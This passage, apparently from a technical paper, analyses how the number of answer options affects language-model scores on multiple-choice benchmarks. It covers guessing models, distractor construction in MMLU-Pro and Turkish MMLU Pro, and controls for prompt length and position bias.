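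In practice, m tends to rise with k, because test makers write distractors to match common mistakes. *Plausible and Proper Multiple-Choice Items for Diagnostic Classification* uses a question that asks for the sample variance of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. The squared deviations from the mean add to 40, and dividing by 4 gives the correct answer, 10. A student who divides by 5 gets 8, and one who forgets to divide gets 40. A two-option version can include only one of these wrong answers, while a ten-option version can include both and several more.

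Suppose a model computes the correct answer to 70% of questions. When it computes a wrong value, that value is among the options 20% of the time with two options, 50% with four and 90% with ten. If the model guesses whenever its value is not listed, it scores 82%, 74% and 70%. Correcting for chance gives 64%, 65% and 67%, so the corrected score rises slightly even though the model's arithmetic is the same.

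Language models depart from this procedure in at least two ways. First, a model may pick the nearest listed value when its own answer isn't an option. In the counting question from the introduction, a model that computes 77 would pick 76 from the four-option list and be marked right. The ten-option list includes 77, so the model would pick that and be marked wrong.

The other is that a model able to reason at length may notice that its result isn't listed, then go back and find the mistake. Suppose the model in the last example corrects half of the errors whose results aren't listed, and otherwise answers wrongly instead of guessing. It then scores 82% with two options, 78% with four and 72% with ten. Its score falls by about ten points even though it never guesses, because a longer list is more likely to include its wrong result, so it notices fewer of its mistakes.

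### Following a cue that the added options lack

Suppose a test has four options written by people, and someone adds six machine-written ones in a slightly different style. A model that cannot tell which answer is right but can detect the difference in style will guess among the original four. It scores 25% with four options, 25% with ten and would still score 25% with a hundred. Its chance-corrected accuracy rises from 0% with four options to 17% with ten, so the added options appear to reveal knowledge that the four-option test missed.

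If the model can also narrow the four originals down to two, it scores 50% throughout. If the correct answer has a cue that no distractor shares, such as much more detail, the model can score 100% throughout. All of these curves are flat, even though none of the models has solved the questions. Chandak and colleagues found that the options alone can reveal a good deal about the correct answers on real tests too.

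When each distractor has some chance s of sharing the cue, the model in effect rules out the distractors without it and guesses among the remaining options. Its curve is therefore the elimination curve, with *e* = 1 − s. We can't tell from the curve whether the model rejected an option because it was false or because it was short.

Weak distractors have a similar but milder effect. A model that follows Luce's rule with v = 9 scores 75% with four options. If six new distractors are each a tenth as tempting as the originals, it scores 9/(9 + 3 + 0.6), or 71%, with ten options. A model that knows two thirds of the answers and guesses the rest would score almost the same, so the evaluator would mistake the effect of poor distractors for firm knowledge.

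### Different models with the same score

The table shows how far apart the curves are at other numbers of options when each kind of model is set to score 75% with four. It gives raw accuracy, with chance-corrected accuracy in brackets.

| Way of answering | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice at every k (flat curve) | 75% (50%) | 75% (67%) | 75% (72%) | 75% (75%) |
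| Know-or-guess, *a* = 0.667 | 83% (67%) | 75% (67%) | 70% (67%) | 67% (67%) |
| Normal impressions, d′ = 1.68 | 88% (77%) | 75% (67%) | 57% (52%) | 23% (22%) |
| Luce's rule, v = 9 | 90% (80%) | 75% (67%) | 50% (44%) | 8% (7%) |
| Elimination, *e* ≈ 0.81 | 91% (81%) | 75% (67%) | 46% (40%) | 5% (4%) |

Even the model that knows two thirds of the answers loses 13 points of accuracy when the number of options rises from two to ten, so some drop in raw accuracy doesn't mean that a model is weak.

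In the table, the chance-corrected score for know-or-guess stays constant as options are added. A fall in the corrected score therefore points to partial knowledge, or to some harm from the longer list, rather than to guessing.

Lee and Son measure this fall with their Bubble Index, the share of chance-corrected accuracy that a model loses between four options and a hundred. They read a high value as a sign that the four-option score exaggerated the model's competence. But a model with a constant v of 9 has a Bubble Index of 89%, and one with a constant d′ of 1.68 has an index of 67%, though neither got worse at telling a correct answer from a wrong one. Their accuracy falls because finding the correct answer among a hundred options is harder than finding it among four, and a four-option score doesn't measure performance on the harder task.

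Lee and Son drew new distractors at random for every trial, much as the formulas assume, so their results also give a rough test of the curves. On the version with harder distractors, Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.8% with four options and 85.7% with a hundred. Given its four-option score, the predictions for a hundred options are 98% under the know-or-guess model, 87% under normal impressions, 72% under Luce's rule and 69% under elimination. EXAONE-4.0-32B, a model from LG, fell from 81.2% to 14.0%, and its predictions, in the same order, are 75%, 31%, 12% and 7%.

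The know-or-guess curve is far off for both models, and no other curve fits both. EXAONE's match with Luce's rule may be partly luck. With a hundred options, EXAONE chose one of the first ten 31 percentage points more often than the correct answer appeared there, so its score depends on the positions of the options as well as on the sentences themselves.

### What the curve can identify

A single option count can't separate the models in the table, since they all score 75% with four options. A second count helps if their predictions are far apart. On 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of five points, so a ten-option test can usually distinguish know-or-guess (70%) from Luce's rule (50%), but it can't distinguish Luce's rule from elimination (46%). Those two are hard to separate even with 1,000 questions, because the standard error is still 1.6 points and the four-option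 score used to set *v* and *e* also has sampling error.

More questions won't help if the true model is a mixture. For example, a model might know 18% of the answers for certain and, on the other questions, rule out each distractor with probability 0.76 and guess among the remaining options. It would score about 90% with two options, 75% with four and 50% with ten. Luce's rule with v = 9 gives the same scores to within about a quarter of a percentage point, although a model following that rule is never certain of anything. The scores differ clearly only with many more options. With a hundred, the mixture scores 21% and Luce's rule 8%.

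Such mixtures are plausible. *Fused SDT/IRT Models for Mixed-Format Exams* (DeCarlo, 2024) combines a signal-detection model for multiple-choice questions with underlying states of knowing and not knowing.

The reason for the ambiguity is clearest if we imagine that each question has a large pool of wrong answers, from which the evaluator draws k − 1 distractors at random. For each question, let w be the share of the pool that the model finds less convincing than the correct answer. The model chooses the correct answer if it finds all k − 1 distractors less convincing, which happens with probability w^(k−1). Its accuracy is the average of w^(k−1) over the questions.

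Every curve in the table corresponds to a different spread of w between 0 and 1. For a pure guesser, w is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and for the elimination model, anywhere between *e* and 1. In the know-or-guess model, w is exactly 1 for a share *a* of the questions and is spread as for a guesser on the rest. For the flat curve, w can be 1 on three quarters of the questions and 0 on the others. Each option count gives only one average, so results from two or three option counts are consistent with many different spreads.

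Firm knowledge is easiest to detect with the longest lists, because w^(k−1) shrinks towards zero unless w is 1 or very close to it. A curve that levels off well above zero therefore suggests that, on some share of questions, the model almost never ranks a wrong answer from the pool above the correct one. The curve doesn't show whether the model knows those answers or relies on a cue that every distractor lacks.

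The same reasoning limits how fast accuracy can fall as options are added. Since w⁹ is the cube of w³, and the average of the cubes is never less than the cube of the average, accuracy with ten options can't be below the cube of accuracy with four. For a model that scores 75% with four options, the limit is 0.75³, or 42%. If it scores 30% with ten, and sampling error can't account for the gap, no mixture of knowing, eliminating and guessing among equally tempting distractors explains the result. Either the new distractors are more tempting than the old ones or the longer list has lowered accuracy in some other way.

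Every model scores 100% at k = 1, so that score doesn't help distinguish the curves, but including it can make a fit look better. For example, if a model follows Luce's rule exactly with v = 9, fitting the know-or-guess formula to its scores with 2, 3, 5 and 10 options gives a best-fitting *a* of 0.60, and the formula accounts for 59% of the variation in the scores. Adding the point at k = 1, as Ren and colleagues did, raises this to 75% without changing *a* or the errors at the other four points.

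Human exams pose a similar problem. San Martín and colleagues report that the guessing parameter is the least stable in the three-parameter model, because a change in how steeply the chance of success rises with ability can offset a small change in guessing. They recommend estimating a separate guessing parameter for each question only when the sample is large.

Second choices can separate some of the models even when the number of options stays the same. Yellott and Curnow, in *Second choices in a visual span of apprehension task*, note that if people either know or guess, a second choice after a wrong first one can reflect only bias. With four options, the know-or-guess model therefore predicts that about 33% of these second choices will be correct, since three options remain. In the other models in the table, some information about the answer remains after a wrong first choice. With the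 same settings, normal impressions predict about 67%, Luce's rule 82% and elimination 87%.

If a language model's option probabilities are available, the evaluator may not need to ask again, because the second most probable letter serves as the second choice. This works only on questions where the most probable letter was wrong. A model that scores 75% on 1,000 questions gets 250 wrong, which is plenty to tell a second-choice accuracy of 33% from one of 67%.

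## Adding options without changing the question

The formulas above assume that adding options leaves the question unchanged and that all the wrong answers are equally tempting. To vary the number of options, an evaluator can delete distractors from a long list, write new ones, draw them from a pool of labelled items or borrow them from other questions. Whatever the method, the intended answer must remain the only right one. If an added option is also right, a model that picks it is marked wrong, and the score doesn't distinguish this from a failed guess.

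### Deleting distractors from a long list

The safest method is to start with a long list of options and remove distractors. If only one of ten options is right, it is still the only right answer among any four that include it. *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) varies the number of options in MMLU-Pro questions this way. *CLEAR* (2026) starts medical questions with a single distractor and adds the others back one at a time.

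Deleting options can still cause problems. An option such as "both 75 and 76" makes no sense once 75 is deleted. A wrong answer key does more damage, because the evaluator may delete the real answer. Suppose the key to the counting question gave 75 as correct. A model that counts properly picks 76 whenever it is an option, and is marked wrong. When 76 has been deleted, the model may pick 75 and be marked right. Its accuracy on that question then falls as options are added back, just as a guesser's would.

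The change in score also depends on which distractors are removed. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of whether models can pick the moral of a fable, compares lists of eight options with lists of five that leave out distractors the tested model had not chosen before. GPT-4o scored 71.7% with eight options and 73.1% with five, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 63.1% and 63.9%. From the eight-option scores, the know-or-guess model predicts 74.1% and 66.3% with five. The models may still have been guessing despite the smaller rises, because removing an option that a model had not chosen seldom changes its answer. Deleting distractors at random, before running any model, avoids this problem.

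The tidiest way to add options is to build nested sets, where each larger set contains the smaller ones, as in the three versions of the counting question in the introduction. For each question, the evaluator puts the distractors in a random order once. The two-option version contains the key and the first distractor, the four-option version contains the key and the first three distractors, and so on. The evaluator can still shuffle the options before showing them to the model.

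Nested sets make individual changes of answer easier to interpret. If a model scores every option separately and picks the highest, adding options can turn its right answers into wrong ones but not the reverse, because any option that outscored the key on the shorter list is still on the longer one. If many answers go from wrong to right, the model must be guessing anew each time or reacting to the order or length of the list. When the evaluator draws each set separately, an answer can also go from wrong to right because the longer list lacks the distractor that misled the model.

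When distractors are added in a single random order, the results depend heavily on chance. If a model prefers only one of nine distractors to the key, that distractor has a one-in-nine chance of appearing when there are two options and a one-in-three chance when there are four. It always appears when there are ten. Averaging over several random orders reduces this variation, but calculations of the standard error should still count all the orders of a question as one question.

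Only questions with enough distractors can appear at every option count. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), which varies the option count in both training and testing, uses only MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions, leaving 9,417 after removing duplicates. Including questions with fewer options would have changed the mix of questions along with the option count.

### Writing new distractors

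Most tests have no spare distractors, so someone has to write more. MMLU-Pro is the best-known example. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo each question with its four existing options and the correct answer, and had it write six more wrong options. The prompt included a worked example about the United Nations Security Council, in which the correct answer is five permanent members with veto power and ten rotating members without it. One of the added options gives the veto to the rotating members instead, and another has seven permanent members and eight rotating ones.

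The questions from an educational website and a set of theorem problems came with solutions but no options, so GPT-4-Turbo had already written their first three distractors. A model therefore wrote every wrong answer to those questions, while the first three distractors for MMLU questions came from the original exams.

A new option produced this way may also be right. The model may lack the subject knowledge needed to avoid other right answers, or it may restate the key in different words. Wang and colleagues therefore added a two-stage review. Experts first checked the answers and threw out unsuitable questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, then helped to find "false negatives", options that the test counted as wrong but that were right. Experts examined the options it flagged and removed those that were right.

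The review recorded 2,266 false negatives. Of these, 1,953 were on MMLU questions, roughly one for every four MMLU questions that had reached this stage. After the removals, 83% of the questions still had ten options.

Some false negatives probably survived. Gemini was prompted only to answer the question, so a second right answer would be found only if Gemini picked it over the key. The method may also have favoured Gemini slightly in the later test, because experts were more likely to remove right answers that Gemini would pick than ones that only other models would pick. However, when experts studied 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on the finished test, they attributed only 2% to a wrong key.

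It is easy to write a second right answer when adding options. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and Khasahmadi (2024) showed this in *MMLU-Pro+* by having GPT-4o write one on purpose for 3,718 MMLU-Pro questions. They also added an option stating that both answers were correct. For a question asking what number times 4 equals 36, GPT-4o added "36/4" to a list that already had 9. Another question asks for a disadvantage of grid search, which tunes a program by trying many settings. The original key is that it runs "reasonably slow" for one kind of statistical model, and GPT-4o added that it is computationally expensive for large datasets. Five of the six models tested chose GPT-4o's answer alone. If an evaluator had added that answer as a distractor, all five would have been marked wrong for an answer that is arguably better than the key.

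Writing obviously wrong options avoids adding right answers, but a model can reject such options without solving the question. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) extended MMLU-Pro's lists to 15 and 20 options to study how models' internal activity changes as questions get harder. They made the new options by altering existing distractors, for example by flipping a sign or changing a unit. One sample question asks for the greatest negative number in a set, and the answer is −4. The added options include 1, 4 and 125, which a model can reject without any mathematics because they are positive. The sample as printed also gives the letters H, I and J to two options each, so a script couldn't match an answer of H, I or J to a single option.

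Scores also depend on the source of the distractors. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) compares distractors written by a language model with ones chosen using a database of linked medical facts. Averaged over six sets of questions, one tested model scored 59.2% with the language model's distractors and 57.1% with the database-guided ones. Another scored 42.2% and 37.0%, respectively. Changing the source partway through the list of options can therefore affect how scores change as options are added.

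Distractors from different writers also leave different cues to the answer. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, estimated how much of Wikipedia relates to each option, without looking at the question, and always picked the option with the most coverage. On four-option science questions, where blind guessing scores 25%, this method scored 34% with the original distractors, 39% with distractors written by Qwen3-80B and 19% with distractors written by GPT-OSS-120B. If an evaluator adds Qwen's distractors to a human-written list, such cues may therefore help a model by a different amount at ten options than at four.

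One remedy is to build the longest list first, with every distractor from the same writer, and then delete distractors at random to make the shorter lists. If the evaluator has to keep the original distractors, randomly mixing them with the new ones before forming the nested sets at least gives every option count the same average proportion of old and new distractors.

### Why scores fell from MMLU to MMLU-Pro

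MMLU-Pro has ten answer options instead of MMLU's four, but Wang and colleagues also changed the questions. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. The know-or-guess model predicts that the extra options alone would lower the score by only two or three points. The changed questions could account for some or all of the other 13 or 14 points, so the drop isn't clear evidence of elimination or shortcuts.

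Before options were added, eight small language models answered 13,937 MMLU questions, and the 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly were removed. Removing these questions would lower scores even if every remaining question kept its four options. For example, a model that scores 87% on the full set and 97% on the removed questions would score about 80% on the rest.

They also added harder questions from other sources. Of the final 12,032 questions, 57% come from MMLU, 34% from the educational website and the rest from two collections of theorem and science problems. In engineering, where 93% of the questions come from the website, Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores largely to long calculations in the new material. History, law, health and philosophy have no new questions, but the filter removed between 35% and 57% of their old ones.

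The effect of step-by-step reasoning also suggests that the questions were harder. GPT-4o's score fell by 34 points between the two tests, from 87.2% to 53.5%, when it answered directly, but by only 16 points when it reasoned first. If the extra options had mainly removed lucky guesses, both drops should have been small.

*MMLU-Pro* compares the two tests but doesn't report scores for the same questions with four and ten options, so its comparison can't separate these causes. For image questions, Yue and colleagues do report the effect of going from four options to ten separately. An evaluator could make this comparison for MMLU-Pro by deleting distractors from the finished test.

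### Drawing from a pool with known labels

For some tasks, an evaluator can draw new distractors from a large pool of labeled items. Lee and Son's Korean spelling task, for example, uses a pool of sentences labeled as correctly or incorrectly spelled. Whether a sentence is correctly spelled doesn't depend on the other options, so the evaluator can combine one sentence that has one label with any number that have the opposite label. The question has only one correct answer as long as the labels are right.

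In some tests, the right answer depends on measurements, such as the results of the training recipes in ArchitectureIQ. If an added recipe does better than the original answer, it becomes the new right answer. The evaluator therefore has to draw distractors only from recipes that did worse, preferably by more than the results vary between runs.

A small rate of wrong labels can spoil a long list. Suppose each distractor has a probability ε of actually being right, independently of the others. The chance that a list contains at least one extra right answer is

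1 − (1 − ε)^(k−1).

With ε at 1%, this is 3% for four options, 9% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Now take a perfect solver that recognises every right answer and picks one of them at random. Its average accuracy is

(1 − (1 − ε)^k)/(kε),

which is the elimination formula from the last section, with *e* equal to 1 − ε.

| Distractors that are actually right | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
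| 1% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 95.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 97.5% | 92.7% | 80.3% | 19.9% |

So a perfect solver on a test where 5% of the distractors are actually correct answers has the same curve as a model that can rule out only 95% of the distractors on a flawless test. Adding more questions would not tell them apart, so the evaluator has to look at the options the model chose.

The same calculation applies to written and borrowed distractors, though their errors tend to cluster on certain questions. This is a good reason to check a sample of distractors before making a list much longer.

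### Borrowing options from other questions

An evaluator can also take distractors from other questions in the same test. People wrote these options, so they should look natural, and anyone can trace where they came from. But the label marking an option as correct or incorrect applies only to its original question.

In *Turkish MMLU Pro*, Bayram (2026) used this method on 12,000 Turkish exam questions in 58 sections, adding five borrowed options to each question's original five. For each question, a search program looked for up to 60 related questions in the same section and collected up to 100 candidate options from them. Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, then chose five. Bayram instructed the model to avoid other correct answers, but it had to pick exactly five even if all the candidates were weak, and it could not reject a question. A program confirmed the source of all 60,000 borrowed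 options, which proves that they were copied accurately but not that they are wrong answers to their new questions.

Bayram found that 981 of the questions also appeared in an earlier five-option test, and ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on both versions. It got 919 right with five options (93.7%) and 815 with ten (83.1%), a fall of 10.6 points (95% interval 8.5 to 12.7). Under the know-or-guess model, the five-option score implies 92.9% with ten options, a fall of 0.8 points, so guessing alone can't explain the result.

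The individual answers say more about the cause.

| Result on the 981 shared questions | Number |
|---|---|
| Right with both five and ten options | 804 |
| Right with five only | 115 |
| Right with ten only | 11 |
| Wrong with both | 51 |

If GPT-6 Astra had solved some questions and guessed afresh on the rest, about 14 of its answers should have changed from right to wrong and about six from wrong to right. Instead, 115 changed from right to wrong. The model chose a borrowed option in 102 of these cases and an original distractor in 11, and gave no valid answer in two.

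Bayram also shuffled the ten options, so the test changed more than the option count. The shuffle changed the order of the original options on 973 questions and the letter of the correct answer on 892. The borrowed options still seem to have caused most of the fall, because only 11 of the lost answers went to the original distractors, the same as the number of answers gained. If the shuffle had been the main problem, more should have gone there.

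A model can choose a borrowed option because it is misleading or because it is correct. The second explanation is especially likely on negatively worded questions. For example, if the question is "Which of these is not a planet?" and the options are Mars, Venus, Jupiter, Saturn and the Moon, almost any option borrowed from another astronomy question, such as Sirius or Halley's Comet, is also correct. Both would be wrong if the question were "Which of these is the largest planet?"

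Bayram flagged negative questions by searching for Turkish words and endings meaning "not", "except" and the like. On the 250 flagged questions among the 981, accuracy fell by 24.4 points, from 88.4% to 64.0%. On the other 731, it fell by 5.9 points. The model went from right to wrong on 66 flagged questions, and on 64 of those it chose a borrowed option. On the full ten-option test, all five models that Bayram tested scored between 21 and 32 points lower on flagged questions than on the rest. On the full five-option test, which only GPT-6 Astra took, the gap was 1.2 points.

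Two reviewers then checked a sample of 200 questions from the full test for additional right answers. The first judged that 47 had more than one defensible answer. The second judged that 31 did and left another 25 unresolved. With the sample weighted to match the full test, the key and a borrowed option were both defensible on 15.6% of questions according to the first reviewer's records and 6.3% according to the second's. If all the unresolved cases had this problem, the second figure would rise to 14.3%.

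If GPT-6 Astra chose evenly between the key and an equally good borrowed option, it would be marked wrong on half of the questions that had both. On the reviewers' figures, that would lower its accuracy by about three to eight points, so ambiguous keys could account for a large part of the 10.6-point fall, perhaps most of it. However, the shared questions may differ from the sample, and a model may favour one right answer over another.

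The audit is also weak evidence. Both reviewers were native Turkish speakers with degrees, but neither was chosen as a specialist in the subjects, and Bayram could not establish whether they had used AI tools. A script had filled in the second reviewer's ratings of individual options, marking every borrowed option as a valid and plausible distractor, so Bayram did not use those ratings. Later corrections to the second reviewer's answers drew on the first reviewer's, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

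Bayram proposes a follow-up with four versions of each question, all run at about the same time:

- Five options in their original order.
- Ten options, with the originals still at A to E and the borrowed ones at F to J.
- Ten options, with borrowed ones mixed in but the originals in the same relative order.
- Ten options in fully random orders, including the order already used.

Comparing the five-option version with the version that puts borrowed options last would show the effect of adding options without moving the originals. Comparing the borrowed-last version with the mixed version would show the effect of changing the originals' letters and positions, and full shuffling would add the effect of changing their order. However, when the originals come first, every correct answer is among the first five letters, which helps a model that favours early letters.

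Bayram has not run this experiment, and it would not show whether the borrowed options are wrong. To check this, Bayram recommends having subject specialists judge the options independently. If test makers can't find five safe distractors for a question, a rebuilt test should also let them add fewer or drop the question.

### How many options are worth having

Makers of AI tests have been adding options, but researchers who study school and university exams have mostly argued for fewer. Rodriguez (2005), in *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items*, reviewed 80 years of research. According to *Distractor Functioning in Modified Items for Test Accessibility* (2014), the review combined 27 published studies and found that cutting the options from five or four to three had, on average, little or no effect on the difficulty of questions, the reliability of scores or how well questions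 separated strong students from weak ones.

Rodriguez also pointed out that shorter questions leave time for more of them, so an exam can cover more of the subject. Good distractors are scarce, and in a passage quoted in Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018), Rodriguez adds that only three options are feasible in most cases.

Functional distractors are scarce. By a common rule of thumb, a wrong answer is a functional distractor if at least 5% of test-takers choose it and those who do tend to have lower overall scores. An option that nobody chooses only adds reading time. If strong students choose an option marked wrong more often than weak students do, the option may be correct or the question may be unclear. Haladyna and Downing (1993) examined three testing programmes in *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* and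 concluded that questions seldom contain more than three useful options.

A long list of mostly useless distractors can produce a misleading curve. If a model can always reject seven of a question's nine distractors but can't tell the other two from the key, it guesses among three options and scores 33% when all ten are shown. Its score with fewer options depends on which distractors are added first.

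| Order of the distractors | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two tempting ones first | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Random order | 89% | 69% | 33% |

Test writers often think of the most tempting wrong answers first and then fill the list with weaker ones. If the model never chooses the weaker ones, its accuracy stays flat from four options to ten, as it would if the model could solve a third of the questions, even though it is guessing on all of them. Drawing nested sets of options at random avoids this false plateau but makes accuracy fall steeply instead, so the evaluator still needs to know which distractors the model ever chooses.

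The number of useful distractors also depends on the test-taker. Fei and colleagues looked for distractors whose popularity among language models changes with the models' ability. They found more than one per question on many recent tests, and newer tests tended to have more. On average, recording which option a model chose gave about twice as much statistical information about its ability as recording only whether it was right. Their results support using well-designed distractors, but more than one useful distractor per question is still far from the nine distractors in a ten-option question.

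Options from other questions may add especially little difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a format in which several questions share one pool of options. When the pool included only three of the nine distractors from each MMMU-Pro question, the task was easier than the usual ten-option version, despite the extra options from other questions. It became harder as each question's remaining distractors were added. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from the questions' own distractors, although a model can also use its answer to one question to narrow down the answers to others.

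There is some evidence that a fourth option can lower human scores by more than guessing predicts. In *More Evidence in Favor of Three-Option Multiple-Choice Tests* (1993), students on a psychology course took tests with four options per question in one semester, and a new group took tests with three in the next. Of the 250 questions, 144 were identical apart from the number of options. The students with three options did better even after correction for guessing, although the know-or-guess model predicts that the corrected scores should match. Partial knowledge may explain some of the difference, but the two groups may also have differed in ability.

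The case for more options is stronger when the test-taker is a language model than when it is a student. Suppose a test-taker knows 60% of the answers and guesses uniformly on the rest. An evaluator needs about 1,550 three-option questions to estimate that 60% as precisely as with 1,000 ten-option questions. The three-option test is still better for students, because they read 4,650 options instead of 10,000. A language model reads quickly and at low cost, while expert-written questions are expensive, so ten options can make better use of each question.

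Long lists also make the curves from the last section easier to tell apart. But these benefits depend on the added distractors being both wrong and tempting. If the evaluator can find only two such distractors, three options will give a more trustworthy score than ten, and the question is a poor choice for a test that varies k.

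## Separating option count from length, position and familiarity

Even when every added distractor is wrong and tempting, going from four options to ten also makes the prompt longer, extends the labels from D to J, and can place the correct answer further down the list. The model may also have seen fewer lists of that length in training. Any of these differences can lower accuracy, and the drop would look much like one caused by guessing or elimination.

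| What changes | How it could lower accuracy | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | The model handles long prompts less well | Pad the short prompts with irrelevant text |
| Place of the key | The model favours early or late options | Put the key in every place equally often |
| Labels | The model seldom answers with H or J | Use one kind of label throughout, and repeat some questions with identical labels |
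| Familiarity | The model has mostly practised on four options | Run very easy questions at every option count |

Lee and Son's hundred-option study is a useful worked example, partly because its controls work for some models and fail for others.

### One misspelled sentence among a hundred

Lee and Son checked a pool of 750 Korean sentences with three spell checkers. A sentence could be a distractor only if none of the three flagged a mistake. They put an error into each of 30 sentences and kept these as targets only if all three checkers flagged them. Half of the errors are in spacing and half in spelling, such as *waenil* for *wenil*, which sound alike.

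The model receives a numbered list of one misspelled target sentence and k − 1 correct sentences as distractors, and replies with the target's number. Lee and Son used 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 options. They ran 1,000 trials for each target at each option count, drawing new distractors and reshuffling the list every time, so each model gave 30,000 answers per option count.

They ran all this twice with the same 30 targets, once with distractors from the lower two of four difficulty levels (the easy pool) and once with distractors from all four (the full pool). A formula sets the levels, mostly from a sentence's length and number of clauses, so "easy" doesn't mean that models or people found those sentences easy.

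Two measures summarise the results. One is the Bubble Index described earlier:

Bubble Index = 1 − (corrected accuracy at k = 100) / (corrected accuracy at k = 4).

The index is 0 for a model that loses nothing and 100% for one that falls to chance. EXAONE 4.0, for example, falls from 74.9% to 13.1% on the full pool after correction, an index of 82%. The other measure, excess primacy, is how often the model picks one of the first ten of a hundred options, minus how often the target is among them. A model that ignores position should score about zero.

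| Model | Easy pool, k = 4 → 100 | Full pool, k = 4 → 100 | Bubble Index, easy / full | Excess primacy in points, easy / full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% → 99.0% | 98.8% → 85.7% | 1% / 13% | 0.5 / 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5% → 98.1% | 97.3% → 71.7% | 1% / 26% | 0.2 / 2.5 |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7% → 95.1% | 89.0% → 56.6% | 2% / 34% | −0.1 / 1.5 |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 98.9% → 80.0% | 92.6% → 21.2% | 19% / 77% | 9.1 / 52.6 |
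| EXAONE 4.0 | 99.8% → 71.4% | 81.2% → 14.0% | 29% / 82% | 1.9 / 31.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro stays near 99% up to a hundred options when the distractors are easy, but falls to 85.7% when they come from the full pool. The paper elsewhere gives 82.7% for the same setting, so the size of the drop is uncertain by a few points. HyperCLOVAX-Think, from the Korean company Naver, scores higher than SK Telecom's A.X-4.0 with four options from the full pool, but 35 points lower with a hundred.

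The 30 errors and each model's knowledge of them are the same in both pools, so the curves differ because the distractors differ. An option-count curve therefore depends on how confusable the distractors are as well as on the model's knowledge. A Bubble Index describes a model tested with a particular pool of distractors, not the model alone.

In this task, adding options also tests more knowledge. A model that recognises *waenil* as an error can still answer wrongly if it also flags a correct sentence. Suppose a model always flags the target, wrongly flags 0.3% of the correct sentences, and picks at random among the sentences it flags. It scores 99.6% with four options and 86.5% with a hundred. The second score is close to Gemini 3 Pro's result on the full pool.

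Mistakes in the labels could have the same effect. If the three spell checkers had missed two real errors among the 750 sentences, a perfect speller would score about 87% with a hundred options. If they had missed three, the score would be about 82%. Someone would have to read the sentences Gemini wrongly picked to know which explanation is right.

### Padding the prompt

On the full pool, the average prompt grows from 285 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) with four options to 3,084 with a hundred. To test whether length alone was hurting performance, Lee and Son added irrelevant text without changing the options. They used Korean prose about astronomy, an English version, rows of symbols and a meaningless Korean list, and put each either before or after the question. This lengthened the four-option prompts to between 1,900 and 2,900 tokens and added 1,600 to 2,650 tokens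 to the hundred-option prompts.

The table gives the worst change in accuracy that any of the eight paddings caused with a hundred options.

| Model | Easy pool | Full pool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.0 points | +1.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| A.X-4.0 | −1.9 | −4.7 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | −19.1 | −2.8 |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | −48.2 | −17.2 |

Prompt length can't explain much of the fall for the two Gemini models and A.X-4.0. A.X-4.0 lost 32 points between four and a hundred options on the full pool, while adding about 2,000 tokens of English to the longest prompts lowered its score by less than five points.

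The control fails for HyperCLOVAX-Think and, on the easy pool, for EXAONE. Both did worst with the English padding. The switch of language seems to matter more than length, because the Korean prose was longer in tokens and did far less harm. But a length effect remains possible, since every kind of padding, in the worse of its placements, lowered EXAONE's score on the easy pool by at least five points. EXAONE's small loss on the full pool is weak evidence against a length effect, because a model scoring 14% has little room to drop.

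Some of the padding even raised scores. The best and worst paddings for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the full pool were 13.7 points apart, and nearly all of that range was above the unpadded prompt's score. It isn't obvious why text about astronomy should help a model find spelling mistakes. Prompt changes that ought to be neutral can evidently move a score by more than many of the differences that evaluators report.

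Another weakness of padding is that it sits outside the list, so it lengthens the prompt without giving the model more items to compare or more numbers to choose from. The easy pool is a better control in this respect. Gemini 3 Pro also had to search a hundred numbered sentences in that pool, with the target anywhere among them, and it was right 99% of the time. The length of the list therefore can't have been its main problem on the full pool.

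### Drift towards the top of the list

With a hundred options from the full pool, EXAONE chose one of the first 20 in 64% of its answers and one of the last 20 in 1%. For HyperCLOVAX-Think, the figures were 71% and 2%. Lee and Son conclude that the weaker models default to early options when they can't tell the sentences apart. The bias toward early options was much smaller on the easy pool, particularly for EXAONE, so the length of the list alone didn't cause most of it.

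The drift might also arise because a model reads down the list and stops at the first sentence that looks wrong. If it always recognises the target and wrongly suspects each correct sentence with probability *f*, it reaches a target at place *p* with probability (1 − *f*)^(*p*−1). Averaging over every place in the list gives the elimination curve, with *e* = 1 − *f*. So a model that stops too early and a model that considers the whole list can have the same option-count curve. Accuracy at each place distinguishes them, because it falls steadily down the list only for the model that stops early.

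EXAONE was probably doing more than this. Its four-option score implies an f of about 14%, and at that value about 95% of its answers should have come from the first 20 places.

The study also shows why random shuffling isn't always enough. On the easy pool with a hundred options, Gemini 3 Pro picked the target about 99% of the time, but only 11.7% of its answers were in the first 20 positions. The target must therefore have been in those positions about 12% of the time, rather than the 20% expected from an even spread. A thousand independent shuffles would almost never produce such a gap.

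Excess primacy, unlike accuracy, accounts for uneven target placement because it compares the model's answers with the targets' actual positions. The trials used fixed random seeds, so the full pool probably had a similar imbalance. A model that chooses mostly from the top of the list will score poorly if the target is seldom there, so EXAONE's 14.0% may well be lower than it would have been with evenly placed targets.

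### Position bias on shorter lists

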